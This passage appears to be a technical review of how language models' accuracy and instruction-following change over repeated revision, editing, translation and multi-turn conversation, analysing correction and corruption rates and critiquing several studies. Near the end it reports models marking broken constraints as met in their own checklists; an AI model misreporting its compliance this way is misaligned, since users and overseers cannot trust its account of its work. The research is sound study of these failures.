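In the recursion, a step can lower the propagation factor γ and still raise the long-run error. Suppose a harsher critique leaves the correction rate c at 0.30 but raises k, the rate at which it spoils right answers, from 0.05 to 0.25. Then γ falls from 0.65 to 0.45, which looks like the improvement that Theorem 6.4 assumes, but the long-run error rises from 14% to 45%. The critique spoils so many right answers that the next answer depends less on whether the previous one was right. The theorem excludes this case only by holding the local error fixed, which for right-or-wrong answers means that a step has to lower γ by raising c.

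### Do real models follow the curve?

Yang and colleagues tested their formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and common sense. They ran only some of the 64 combinations because of the cost. In each round, the model saw the question and its latest answer, but none of its earlier ones. They estimated c and k from a single round of revision, then compared the curve these values predicted with the accuracy measured over five rounds.

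The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones, though Yang and colleagues judged this by plotting them together rather than by calculating the prediction error. Because the rates come from the first round, the identity guarantees a match for that round, apart from sampling error. Only rounds two to five therefore test the predictions.

Five rounds are enough to test the long-run value only when accuracy converges quickly. If each round closes 35% of the remaining distance to that value, five rounds close 88% of it. If each round closes 5%, five rounds close only 23%, and the formula could fit the measured accuracies well while leaving the long-run value uncertain. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B came closer to its predicted limit in five rounds than Qwen2.5-7B did, as the formula predicts from their rates.

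Liu and Meng tested the break-even rule on three sets of questions, two in mathematics and one that requires several steps of everyday reasoning. They found that revision avoided losses only in models with a corruption rate below 0.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and OpenAI's o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 and four others lost accuracy. (Liu and Meng give the total number of models as seven, although these results add up to eight.)

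A later experiment lowered the corruption rate by changing the prompt. With a "verify-first" prompt, which makes checking the answer the first step, GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate fell from 2% to 0%, and revising went from losing 6.2 points to gaining 0.2. Because only the prompt changed, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between models. The same prompt made a negligible difference to models that already had a corruption rate below 0.5%.

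Even a small corruption rate can add up over rounds. A rate of 2% can't lower accuracy by more than 2 points in one round, so GPT-4o-mini's original loss of 6.2 points must have taken several rounds.

The tiny gain under the new prompt also fits the identity. If k is zero, accuracy can't fall, but it rises by only (1 − p)c, which is close to zero if the model corrects few of its mistakes. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can prevent losses, but that substantial gains need a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training.

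However, the 0.5% boundary can't be a general rule, because the break-even corruption rate depends on both c and p. At the same correction rate, it is much higher for a model with more mistakes to fix. At 95% accuracy, breaking even takes a correction rate of at least 9.5% if the corruption rate is 0.5%, and at least 38% if it is 2%.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answer multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, and then critique and revise its answers. By their counts, the model corrupted 52% of its right answers and corrected only 19% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose from 16.5% to 23.5%, because it had started with about five wrong answers for every right one. If these rates held, accuracy would level off at about 27%,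 so further rounds would have added little.

### When questions have different rates

The curve is calculated with constant c and k, but the average rates over all questions can change even if each question's rates are fixed. Suppose a test has two equally large groups of questions, and a model starts with half of each group right. On the "fixable" questions, each round corrects 60% of the wrong answers and spoils none of the right ones. On the "fragile" questions, each round corrects no wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones.

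In the first round, the average correction rate is 30% and the average corruption rate is 5%, just as in the earlier example. Someone who measured only those averages would predict a steady rise towards 85.7%. The real accuracy peaks in the third round and then falls:

| Accuracy after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixable questions | 50% | 80% | 92% | 96.8% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 100% |
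| Fragile questions | 50% | 45% | 40.5% | 36.5% | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 62.5% | 66.3% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 64.5% | 50% |
| Prediction from the averages | 50% | 62.5% | 70.6% | 75.9% | 79.3% | 81.6% | 85.7% |

After five rounds the prediction is 17 points too high, and in the long run the model ends up where it started. The early rounds correct most of the fixable mistakes, so the remaining wrong answers are mainly ones that revision cannot correct. By the fourth round, the average correction rate has dropped from 30% to 2.9%, while the average corruption rate has dropped only to 2.7%. The break-even accuracy is then 51%, below the actual 66.6%.

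Yang and colleagues' theory allows each question to have its own rates. They assume that the average rates stay constant across rounds only when they move from single questions to a whole test. They checked this assumption on Llama 3 8B, where both averages stayed nearly constant. Their good fits on other models also suggest that the averages didn't change much within five rounds.

In programming, wrong answers seem to differ greatly in how fixable they are. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* reports on GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repairing their own programs over up to ten attempts. A failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. In 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, the model repeated the same wrong program for all ten attempts, so the correction rate for those cases was effectively zero.

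In the same experiments, 53% of the total improvement came from the first repair attempt. This doesn't show that the rates changed, because a constant-rate curve also rises fastest at the start. If c + k were 0.53, for example, the first round would close 53% of the distance to the limit. A plateau doesn't show whether the rates changed either. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy was mostly flat after the first of five rounds, but the model could have either reached its long-run accuracy or run out of fixable mistakes.

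Longer runs give a more direct test. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models repeatedly look for and fix bugs in 800 programs, for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the model was given only the current version of the program. If every correct program were equally likely to be broken, it would not matter whether the run began with a correct program or an incorrect one.

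The rate at which the models corrupted correct programs depended on whether a run began with a correct program or a wrong one, so a single value of k can't describe both kinds of run. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrote whole files with some randomness in its sampling, it corrupted correct programs at a rate of 1.5% per round in runs that began with a correct program and 0.5% in runs that began with a wrong one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 1.6% and 0.3%.

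The damage was much greater when the models had to fix one bug at a time. In runs that began with a correct program, Gemini's corruption rate was 21.6% per round and its correction rate only 2.0%. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would settle at about 8%.

Without randomness, the same program always leads to the same next version, so once a version repeats, the process loops forever. Wang-Lin and colleagues found that some of these loops alternated between a right version and a wrong one. In those loops, whether the final output is right depends only on the round in which the process stops.

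### Predicting results for new questions

Reitich tested how well measured rates predict a step's effect on new problems. The problems were generated arithmetic expressions at five levels of nesting. In the step, Mistral, an open model, solved each problem again after seeing a worked solution from Llama 3.2. Reitich estimated c and k from two batches of problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third.

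When the new batch had the same mix of levels, one overall pair of rates worked as well as a separate pair for each level, with both predictions off by about 0.8 points on average. When the new problems all came from a single level, predictions from the overall rates were off by 7.1 points and those from the separate rates by 3.8. The overall rates had looked accurate on the original mix partly because their errors at different levels cancelled out.

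This matters for repeated revision because each round changes the mix of questions that are still wrong, even if the test stays the same. Estimating each group of questions separately can reduce the error, but only if someone knows how to group them. Arithmetic problems can be grouped by level of nesting. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Reitich tried six features, such as length and number of sentences, and found only weak differences between groups.

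A related test concerned two different steps in a row. If their rates are c₁ and k₁ for the first step and c₂ and k₂ for the second, the chance that a wrong answer ends up right should be

c₁(1 − k₂) + (1 − c₁)c₂

A wrong answer ends up right after two steps if the first step corrects it and the second leaves it right, or if the first fails and the second corrects it. This calculation assumes that the second step is equally likely to break any answer that is right after the first, whether it was right from the start or only just corrected. It also assumes that all wrong answers are equally fixable.

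That assumption does not hold for the fixable and fragile questions. Using the average rates for both rounds, the formula gives an answer that starts out wrong a 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 49.5% chance of being right after two rounds. The true figure is 42%, because two rounds correct 84% of the wrong answers to fixable questions and none of those to fragile ones.

In Reitich's experiment, Mistral first revised its answer using Llama 3.2's solution, and Qwen 2.5 then checked the result and replaced it if it seemed wrong. When all the rates came from the same batch of problems, the combined calculation differed from the observed result by 2 to 6 points on average, and by up to 13 points for one type of problem.

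Predictions for a new batch varied more in accuracy. In one case, overall rates predicted a final accuracy on pairs of linear equations that was 12 points too high. Rates measured separately for that type of problem reduced the error to 1.7 points. Separate rates also improved the predictions for all five levels of arithmetic, though the prediction for the deepest level was still off by 6 points.

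### Deciding when to stop

With constant rates, the break-even rule can show whether to start revising but not when to stop. As long as c + k is below 1, a model that starts below c/(c + k) approaches it without passing it, so every round helps. The stopping point then depends on how large a gain justifies another round. In the example that started at 60%, the five rounds add 9.0, 5.9, 3.8, 2.5 and 1.6 points, so someone who requires at least 2 points per round would stop after the fourth.

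If the rates change, measuring them again after each round can show when accuracy peaks. For the fixable and fragile questions, accuracy going into the third round is 66.3%, below the measured threshold of about 70%, so the rule correctly calls for another round. Going into the fourth, the threshold has fallen to 51%, and the rule correctly calls for stopping. If the rule used only the first round's rates, it would never call for stopping.

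These measurements require questions with known answers that resemble the ones the model will face in use. They are also least precise where small errors are most likely to change the decision. A model with 95% accuracy on a 200-question test gets only ten answers wrong, so one more correction changes the estimate of c by 10 percentage points.

Large effects are easier to act on. When Reitich reversed the roles and gave Mistral's solutions to Llama 3.2, the estimated rates predicted a loss of accuracy at every level of nesting. Skipping that step kept average accuracy at 85%, rather than the 65% that resulted from running it.

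Differences between questions make overall predictions worse, but they also mean that revising selectively could help. If one could recognise the fixable questions and revise only their answers, accuracy after five rounds would be 75% instead of 64.5%. Zhang tested this idea for a single round of revision, with classifiers that use the first answer and signals such as the model's confidence in it to decide whether to ask for a second.

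Selective revision worked well in some cases. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on yes/no questions from 80.8% to 86.0%, while revising every answer reduced it to 72.3%. In other cases the classifier blocked useful changes. On questions about whether a correlation supports a causal claim, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision left it at 56.1%.

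Zhang also tested a procedure that chose, for each model and task, whether to revise never, always or selectively. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy still did worse than keeping every first answer. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not confirm that all the classifiers were tested on questions held out from training.

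## Does drift keep growing over rounds, or does it level off?

By some measures, drift could in principle grow for as long as the rounds continue, whereas an error rate can't pass 100%. Dongre and colleagues found that drift levelled off within a few rounds, although a well-known argument implies that errors in long outputs must compound until the output fails. Their models still had access to the original task, however, and experiments without that access have mostly found continued loss, or a levelling-off far from the target.

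### The argument from compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that text written one token at a time must eventually go wrong. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text off every path to a correct answer. A text of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a text of 69 tokens has an even chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. Cutting e to 0.1% raises the chance for 1,000 tokens to 37%, but the chance of being correct still falls towards zero as the text gets longer.

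Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its three assumptions: that e is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun described independence as a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

The formula holds even if errors are not independent, as long as e is the chance that a token leaves the correct paths when all earlier tokens have stayed on them.

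The assumption of a constant e is weaker. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only a few tokens decide whether an answer succeeds, and cites a measurement in which 9% of tokens in natural text counted as key. A model's performance on tasks correlated closely with how well it predicted those tokens, while its predictions of the other 91% hardly mattered. If only the key tokens can ruin an answer, and e is 1% for each of them, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 40% chance of being correct. But as long as the share of key tokens stays at 9%, the chance of success still decays exponentially with length, though about eleven times more slowly.

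If a text can recover from errors, its chance of being on track levels off above zero. Miranda describes an alternative with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning. If a text has a 1% chance per token of leaving the track and a 5% chance of returning, its chance of being on track falls towards 5/(5 + 1) = 83%. This is the formula for long-run accuracy, c/(c + k), applied to tokens instead of rounds.

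Models sometimes recover from errors. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that a model reasoning in writing can make a wrong estimate and then revise it. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits systems that use a proof checker, but gives no results.

### Long tasks as a check on the argument

If models often made unrecoverable errors, they couldn't complete long tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. This was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

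Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens during a 27-hour task. For (1 − e)ⁿ to give a 50% success rate, e would have to be about 1 in 144,000. Either fatal errors are that rare, or models correct many of the errors they make. We can't tell which from the time horizon, and it is compatible with exponential decay at a rate that falls with each new model. If there is such decay, it is slow enough that models can still complete very long tasks.

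How success changes with task length is a more direct test. Suppose a model completes 90% of tasks that take people two minutes. If thirty-minute tasks have fifteen times as many steps, the formula predicts that it completes only 21% of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. This doesn't look like a constant error rate per step. However, human time is only a rough guide to the number of steps, since a half-hour task may have many easy steps or one hard one.

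A 50% success rate is also a low standard for delegated work. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It adds that agents perform substantially worse when evaluators score their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm, so work that counts as a success can still contain errors.

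Agents on software tasks can usually run their code and see the results, so their horizons don't show how far a model would get with only its own earlier text to build on.

### A recurrence in which drift settles

Dongre and colleagues propose that drift, measured as KL divergence from GPT-4.1, behaves like a quantity with a resting level. They describe its course with this recurrence:

next divergence = current divergence + systematic change + noise − effect of a reminder

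The systematic change depends on the current divergence. If it is negative when divergence is high and positive when divergence is low, it pulls the divergence towards a level, D*, at which the expected change is zero. The paper gives this bound:

distance from D* after t rounds ≤ λᵗ × starting distance + (largest noise − average reminder effect)/(1 − λ)

Here λ is between 0 and 1 and has the same role as the propagation factor γ in Xu and colleagues' recursion.

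Like Xu and colleagues' theorem, this bound assumes its main point. The proof sketch requires the systematic change to be monotone, meaning that it only rises or only falls as divergence increases, and then introduces a λ below 1. But a change that rises with divergence is also monotone, and it would make divergence grow faster and faster. The bound therefore describes levelling off without explaining it. Dongre and colleagues present it as a way to interpret their data, not as a universal proof.

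The bound also fails when reminders are strong, because it can fall below zero and a distance can't be negative. According to the paper, reminders lower the resting level once their average effect exceeds the noise, but the last term of the bound is then negative. For example, if λ is 0.5, the starting distance is 10, the largest noise is 1 and the average reminder effect is 2, the bound is 3 after one round, 0.5 after two and −0.75 after three.

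The sketch limits how far the divergence can be above D*, but mistakenly treats this as a limit on the distance in both directions. A strong reminder pushes the divergence below D*, which can increase its distance from D*. In this example, a constant reminder effect of 2 would lower the resting level itself by 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4.

### Reminders in two experiments

The first experiment, the bullet-point task, ran for eight rounds. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, contained the rules and told the model to check every rule before it answered. Dongre and colleagues inserted reminders at rounds 3 and 6, although their sample run has one at round 4.

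The second experiment used τ-bench, which simulates conversations between customers and the service agents of a shop or an airline. The model under test played the customer, with a profile and a goal, and received reminders of the goal at rounds 4 and 7. In one conversation, its instructions were to fly economy, avoid flights before 11 am and not disclose a date of birth. The model followed the profile at first but later gave the date of birth.

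OpenAI's o1 judged how well each reply fitted the customer's profile and goal, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages over all rounds were:

| Model playing the customer | Divergence without reminders | Divergence with reminders | Judge's score without reminders | Judge's score with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
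| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Reminders reduced divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the judge's scores by 16% to 27%, but a third measure, similarity in meaning to GPT-4.1's replies, fell slightly for the two smaller models and rose slightly for the largest. The judge's scores aren't independent evidence, because the judge's instructions presented GPT-4.1's reply as ideal.

Without reminders, drift levelled off short of full alignment. Divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band from the early rounds to the late ones, and all three models averaged slightly below 3 on the judge's scale, where 3 means "partially aligned", with important details missing or irrelevant ones added. With reminders, they averaged slightly above 3.

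### Evidence for a restoring force

To test whether something pulls divergence back to a resting level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of the bullet-point task:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

They read a negative slope b as a restoring force and estimated the resting level as −a/b.

| Model and condition | Slope b | Estimated resting level |
|---|---|---|
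| GPT-4.1, no reminders | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no reminders | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reminders | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no reminders | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reminders | −2.44 | 17.6 |

But a negative slope doesn't require any such force. Rolls of a die average 3.5, so the next roll is on average 2.5 lower after a 6 and 2.5 higher after a 1. A line fitted to these changes against the current roll would have a slope of −1 and an estimated resting level of 3.5, even though no roll affects the next. It would explain half of the variation in the changes, since half comes from the current roll and half from the next. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the slope was −1.05 and the line explained 49% of the variation, almost exactly what independent draws around a fixed average would give.

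A slope of −1 is still evidence against accumulation. In the recursion, the propagation factor is 1 + b, where b is the slope, so a slope of −1 means that none of one round's divergence carries over to the next. If 80% carried over, a model that started with only its local error would have about four times as much error by round 8. The results suggest that each round produced roughly the same amount of new divergence, regardless of how much the previous round had.

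The slope of −2.44 for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders contradicts the theory, whose bound requires the distance between divergence and its resting level to shrink each round. The slope implies that this distance is multiplied by −1.44 each round, so a divergence 1 unit above the resting level would be 1.44 units below it in the next round and 2.07 units above it in the one after that. This may be because a single line can't describe both ordinary rounds and rounds with a reminder.

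The estimates also seem to rest on only seven points per line, the changes between eight rounds. The paper reports a rank correlation for each of the six lines, and all six are multiples of 1/28, as rank correlations between seven pairs of untied values must be. With so few points, this method gives a negative slope on average even for a random walk, which never levels off.

Dongre and colleagues report that the resting level consistently fell under reminders, but the estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. With seven points per line, both this rise and the fall for the smaller Llama model could easily be chance.

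The paper also doesn't establish how far from the reference the models settled, because its reported divergences vary widely. Llama 3.1 70B has a divergence of 0.25 without reminders in one table, the lowest of three models, but 6.88 in the τ-bench averages, the highest. GPT-4.1's divergence from itself is below 0.05 in one passage, about 0.7 in a figure and 1.8 in the estimate of its resting level. Comparisons within a table may still be sound.

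Divergence can also stay flat while the conversation moves away from its goal. GPT-4.1 was given the same history as the tested model, including any replies that had already drifted. If that history influenced both models in the same way, their probabilities would stay close. But GPT-4.1 had the original goal in its context, which should have limited this effect.

### Translation without the original text

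In both of those experiments, the model still had access to the original task in later rounds. Mohamed and colleagues instead ran translation chains in which each round began with only the latest English version. They put 150 texts from each of three collections (news, book summaries and film scripts) through 100 rounds. When Llama 3.1 8B translated the news articles, factual accuracy fell on average more than four times as steeply through Thai as through French.

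The most complex chains levelled off very quickly. In one, two models translated each text through French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round. The original article supported only 5.4% of the statements in the new version after 10 rounds, and 4% after 100. Accuracy fell little between those rounds because it was already close to zero.

In other chains, drift showed no sign of leveling off. When models rephrased 30 news articles, with instructions to keep the full meaning, factual accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds.

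The main translation experiments prompted the model to preserve all the meaning and context. Its translations kept more facts when the prompt was stricter and fewer when it was looser.

In the recursion, a strict prompt probably lowers η, the new error in each round, but it can't restore facts that are already lost. If all inherited error passes on, γ is 1, and a lower η slows the loss without limiting the total. The loss then stops only if the model stops making new errors. This seems to have happened in the English–French chain at near-zero temperature, which settled close to its target.

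### Paraphrases that settle into cycles

The paraphrases that Wang and colleagues studied also had no anchor, yet they settled into alternating between two similar wordings. To explain this, the researchers measured how well a model could predict each version from its neighbours. At first, predicting the next paraphrase from the current one was far easier than the reverse. Over the rounds, both directions became easier and the gap closed. Paraphrasing a paraphrase can reproduce the earlier text, so the model tends to go back and forth once both directions are highly predictable.

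If this explanation is right, other reversible tasks should also produce cycles. Wang and colleagues tested four on paragraphs, again measuring the similarity between versions two rounds apart. Translation scored 0.87, polishing 0.86, clarification 0.83 and making informal text formal 0.65, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing. A single paraphrase had a similarity of 0.32 to the text it came from.

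The cycles were hard to break. In another test, editing 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around. Raising the temperature made successive versions differ more, but they kept alternating until the output became nonsense. When the model was also given the previous version, it settled into a cycle of three wordings instead of two.

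Many of these paraphrases may have been close to what the user wanted if the goal was to express the same meaning in other words, and models with stronger cycles tended to preserve more of the meaning. A user who wanted a variety of wordings got very little. The text could also still have been changing slowly, since a score of 0.80 means that about a fifth of it differed between matching versions.

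The setup may explain why these chains settled while the rephrased news articles kept losing facts. Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates each round and used the most probable one as the next input, which removes much of the randomness. Using less probable candidates weakened the cycles but preserved less of the meaning. Their chains also ran for 15 rounds instead of 100. They measured wording and general meaning, so a changed name or number might have made little difference to the scores.

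### Documents edited up to a hundred times

Repeated editing is closer to how people use these models at work. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested it with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back into a single list in date order. Any difference from the original document counts as an error. Each edit is a separate round. The model sees the current files and an instruction, but not the original document or the earlier conversation.

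The experiment covered 19 models and 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles and sheet music. For each kind, a program split the document into parts and compared their content, so changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg would not count as a loss, but changing it to 800 g would count as a large one. After 20 rounds, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about half.

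Laban and colleagues extended the chains to 100 rounds for four GPT models:

| Content score after round | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7% | 72.9% | 66.2% | 62.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.4% | 49.3% | 39.3% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

The loss slowed but didn't stop. GPT-5.4 lost 13.5 points between rounds 10 and 50 and another 7.5 between rounds 50 and 100. If it had kept losing the same share of the remaining content as in the first ten rounds, only about 10% would have been left at round 100, instead of 58.7%. The score could still level off somewhere below 58.7%, but even that would be far from the target of an unchanged document.

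About 80% of the total loss behind these averages came from sudden large failures, in which one pair of edits lowered a document's score by at least 10 points. Many other pairs left the document almost intact. LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant risk of error, can be checked against these failures by using pairs of edits in place of tokens. GPT-5.4 had a large failure in 13.9% of documents during the first pair. If that risk had stayed constant, 78% of documents would have had at least one large failure after ten pairs, but the actual figure was 55%.

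Differences between documents probably explain much of this gap, just as differences between questions changed the correction and corruption rates. Most models handled Python code with almost no loss, while many other document types failed early, so the documents that survived the first few pairs were mostly the easier ones. The experiment also reused the same edits in rotation, and a document that had survived an edit once may have been more likely to survive it again.

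A flat curve isn't necessarily a good sign. GPT-5 Nano, one of the weakest models, lost the fewest points between rounds 10 and 20 (1.4) because its score had already fallen to 11.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 5.7 points over the same rounds and finished at 80.9%.

Scores also varied widely with test conditions. After 20 rounds, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Its score in the main experiment was 71.5%. Removing unrelated files from the context raised this to 77.8%, while giving the model tools to read and write files and run code lowered it to 68.3%, although Laban and colleagues used a basic setup and a better one might help. Newer models may also lose less, since GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 rounds and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%.

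Short tests poorly predicted how models performed in these long runs. GPT-5's score fell from 91.5% after two rounds to 48.3% after twenty, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 91.1% to 64.1%.

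## Does restating the instructions keep the output within them?

A reminder explicitly restates an instruction in the newest message, so the model doesn't have to pick it out of thousands of tokens of earlier text. In Dongre and colleagues' experiments, reminders reduced drift modestly but did not eliminate it.

The case for reminders rests on the assumption that output drifts because the instructions have dropped out of the context window, or are still there but have little influence on what the model writes next. Repeating them could fix either problem. It may do little if the model is following a newer request that conflicts with an old constraint, or building on a bad draft of its own.

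### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested restatement on conversations in which the user reveals a task bit by bit. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into "shards". One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A model that answers before the message about melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

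GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per message. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the shards ran out, so the model often had several attempts and needed only one correct answer.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given whole. Splitting the instructions lost little information, since models kept 95.1% of their original scores when all the pieces came in a single message. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Over ten runs of each conversation, the gap between a model's good and bad runs more than doubled, while the score of its good runs fell by only 16%.

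Laban and colleagues then tried two kinds of restatement on four of the tasks. In the "snowball" version, every user message repeated all the earlier shards before adding a new one. In the "recap" version, the conversation ran as before and a final message listed all the shards.

| Average score | Complete instruction | All shards in one message | Shards in separate messages | Snowball | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
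| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

The snowball recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The recap recovered 44% and 52%, but it isn't a realistic remedy, since nobody knows in advance which message of a real conversation will be the last. According to the conference version of the paper (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), the recap message also told the model its earlier solutions were wrong, which is outside feedback.

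Even with that help, the recap did much worse than a clean start, in which the model sees the task but no earlier attempt. GPT-4o failed 40.9% of the split conversations, and the recap fixed 43% of those failures. From a clean start, with all the shards in one message, GPT-4o failed 9.1% of the time. Even if all of those failures were on tasks it also failed in conversation, a clean start would have fixed at least 78% of the failed conversations. The instructions were complete, explicit and recent in both cases, but the recap conversations also contained the model's earlier attempts.

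Laban and colleagues identify four behaviors behind the losses. Models answer before they have enough information, rely too heavily on their own wrong answers, give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to the middle ones, and write long replies that introduce assumptions. Only the neglect of the middle messages resembles forgetting. Warning the models at the start that the conversation would probably be long and underspecified raised scores by about 1%.

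### Repeats on newer models

Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy. When Laban's team reran its test, the average loss was 33% instead of 39%, according to The Decoder's February 2026 news report, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and found a loss of 13.7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o.

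Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the snowball and the recap with ten models that answered questions using search systems. Restatement recovered the whole loss with some search systems, all of which first extract names or keywords from the query, and part of it with the others. But the restated text also went into the search query, so it could bring up better evidence as well as remind the model of the question. Handa and Azad note that Laban and colleagues saw no full recovery without search.

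### Models that restate a rule while breaking it

In the split conversations, the model didn't have the full instructions until the end. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, instead gave models all the constraints at the start and tested whether the models could still state them later. The test, DriftBench, has 38 research briefs from 24 fields, each with five to eight hard constraints and a list of banned moves. Seven models wrote research proposals to fit the briefs. The original analysis covered 2,146 runs. The revised analysis covers 2,116 because Kruthof removed 30 left over from an abandoned pilot.

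There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the user did |
|---|---|
| Single answer | Asked for one proposal |
| Neutral | Wrote "Continue." four times, then asked for a final version |
| Pressure | Asked for four improvements, such as more novelty or "one more component", then for a final version |
| Checkpointed | Applied the same pressure, but had the model go back over the brief after rounds 2 and 4 |

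After each of the first five rounds, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, to reproduce the objective, constraints and banned moves. The answers never entered the main conversation, so these probes could not act as reminders. Models passed almost perfectly, reproducing at least 80% of the items in every final probe that wasn't cut short by a length limit.

The models' proposals were less faithful to the briefs than their restatements were. One brief on measles outbreaks excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite set the minimum at 1,000 in the first round and kept it there through the final proposal, where its checklist marked the constraint as met. Yet in the probe after round 5, it correctly restated the minimum as 10,000.

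Kruthof defines the "knows-but-violates" rate as the share of runs under pressure in which the model passes the final probe but a language-model judge gives the proposal less than full marks for keeping to the constraints.

| Model that wrote the proposals | Rate with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate with GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
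| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The rates depend heavily on the judge because most proposals were close to the cut-off. Only a 4 on the 0-to-4 scale counts as compliant, and 84.5% of the scores under pressure were 3 or 4. GPT-5.4 scored proposals about half a point lower than Opus on average, which was enough to put many of them below the cut-off. Pressure lowered the average score by about the same amount with either judge, from 3.77 to 3.45 with Opus and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4.

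"Violates" also overstates many of these cases. As judge, Opus gave 91% of the flagged runs a 3, which means that the proposal stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. But Opus also gave a 3 to the measles proposal, whose minimum was a tenth of the required one. Four human raters, who did not know which condition a proposal came from, were stricter. They found a clear violation in 2 of 26 single-answer proposals and in 15 of 41 written under pressure.

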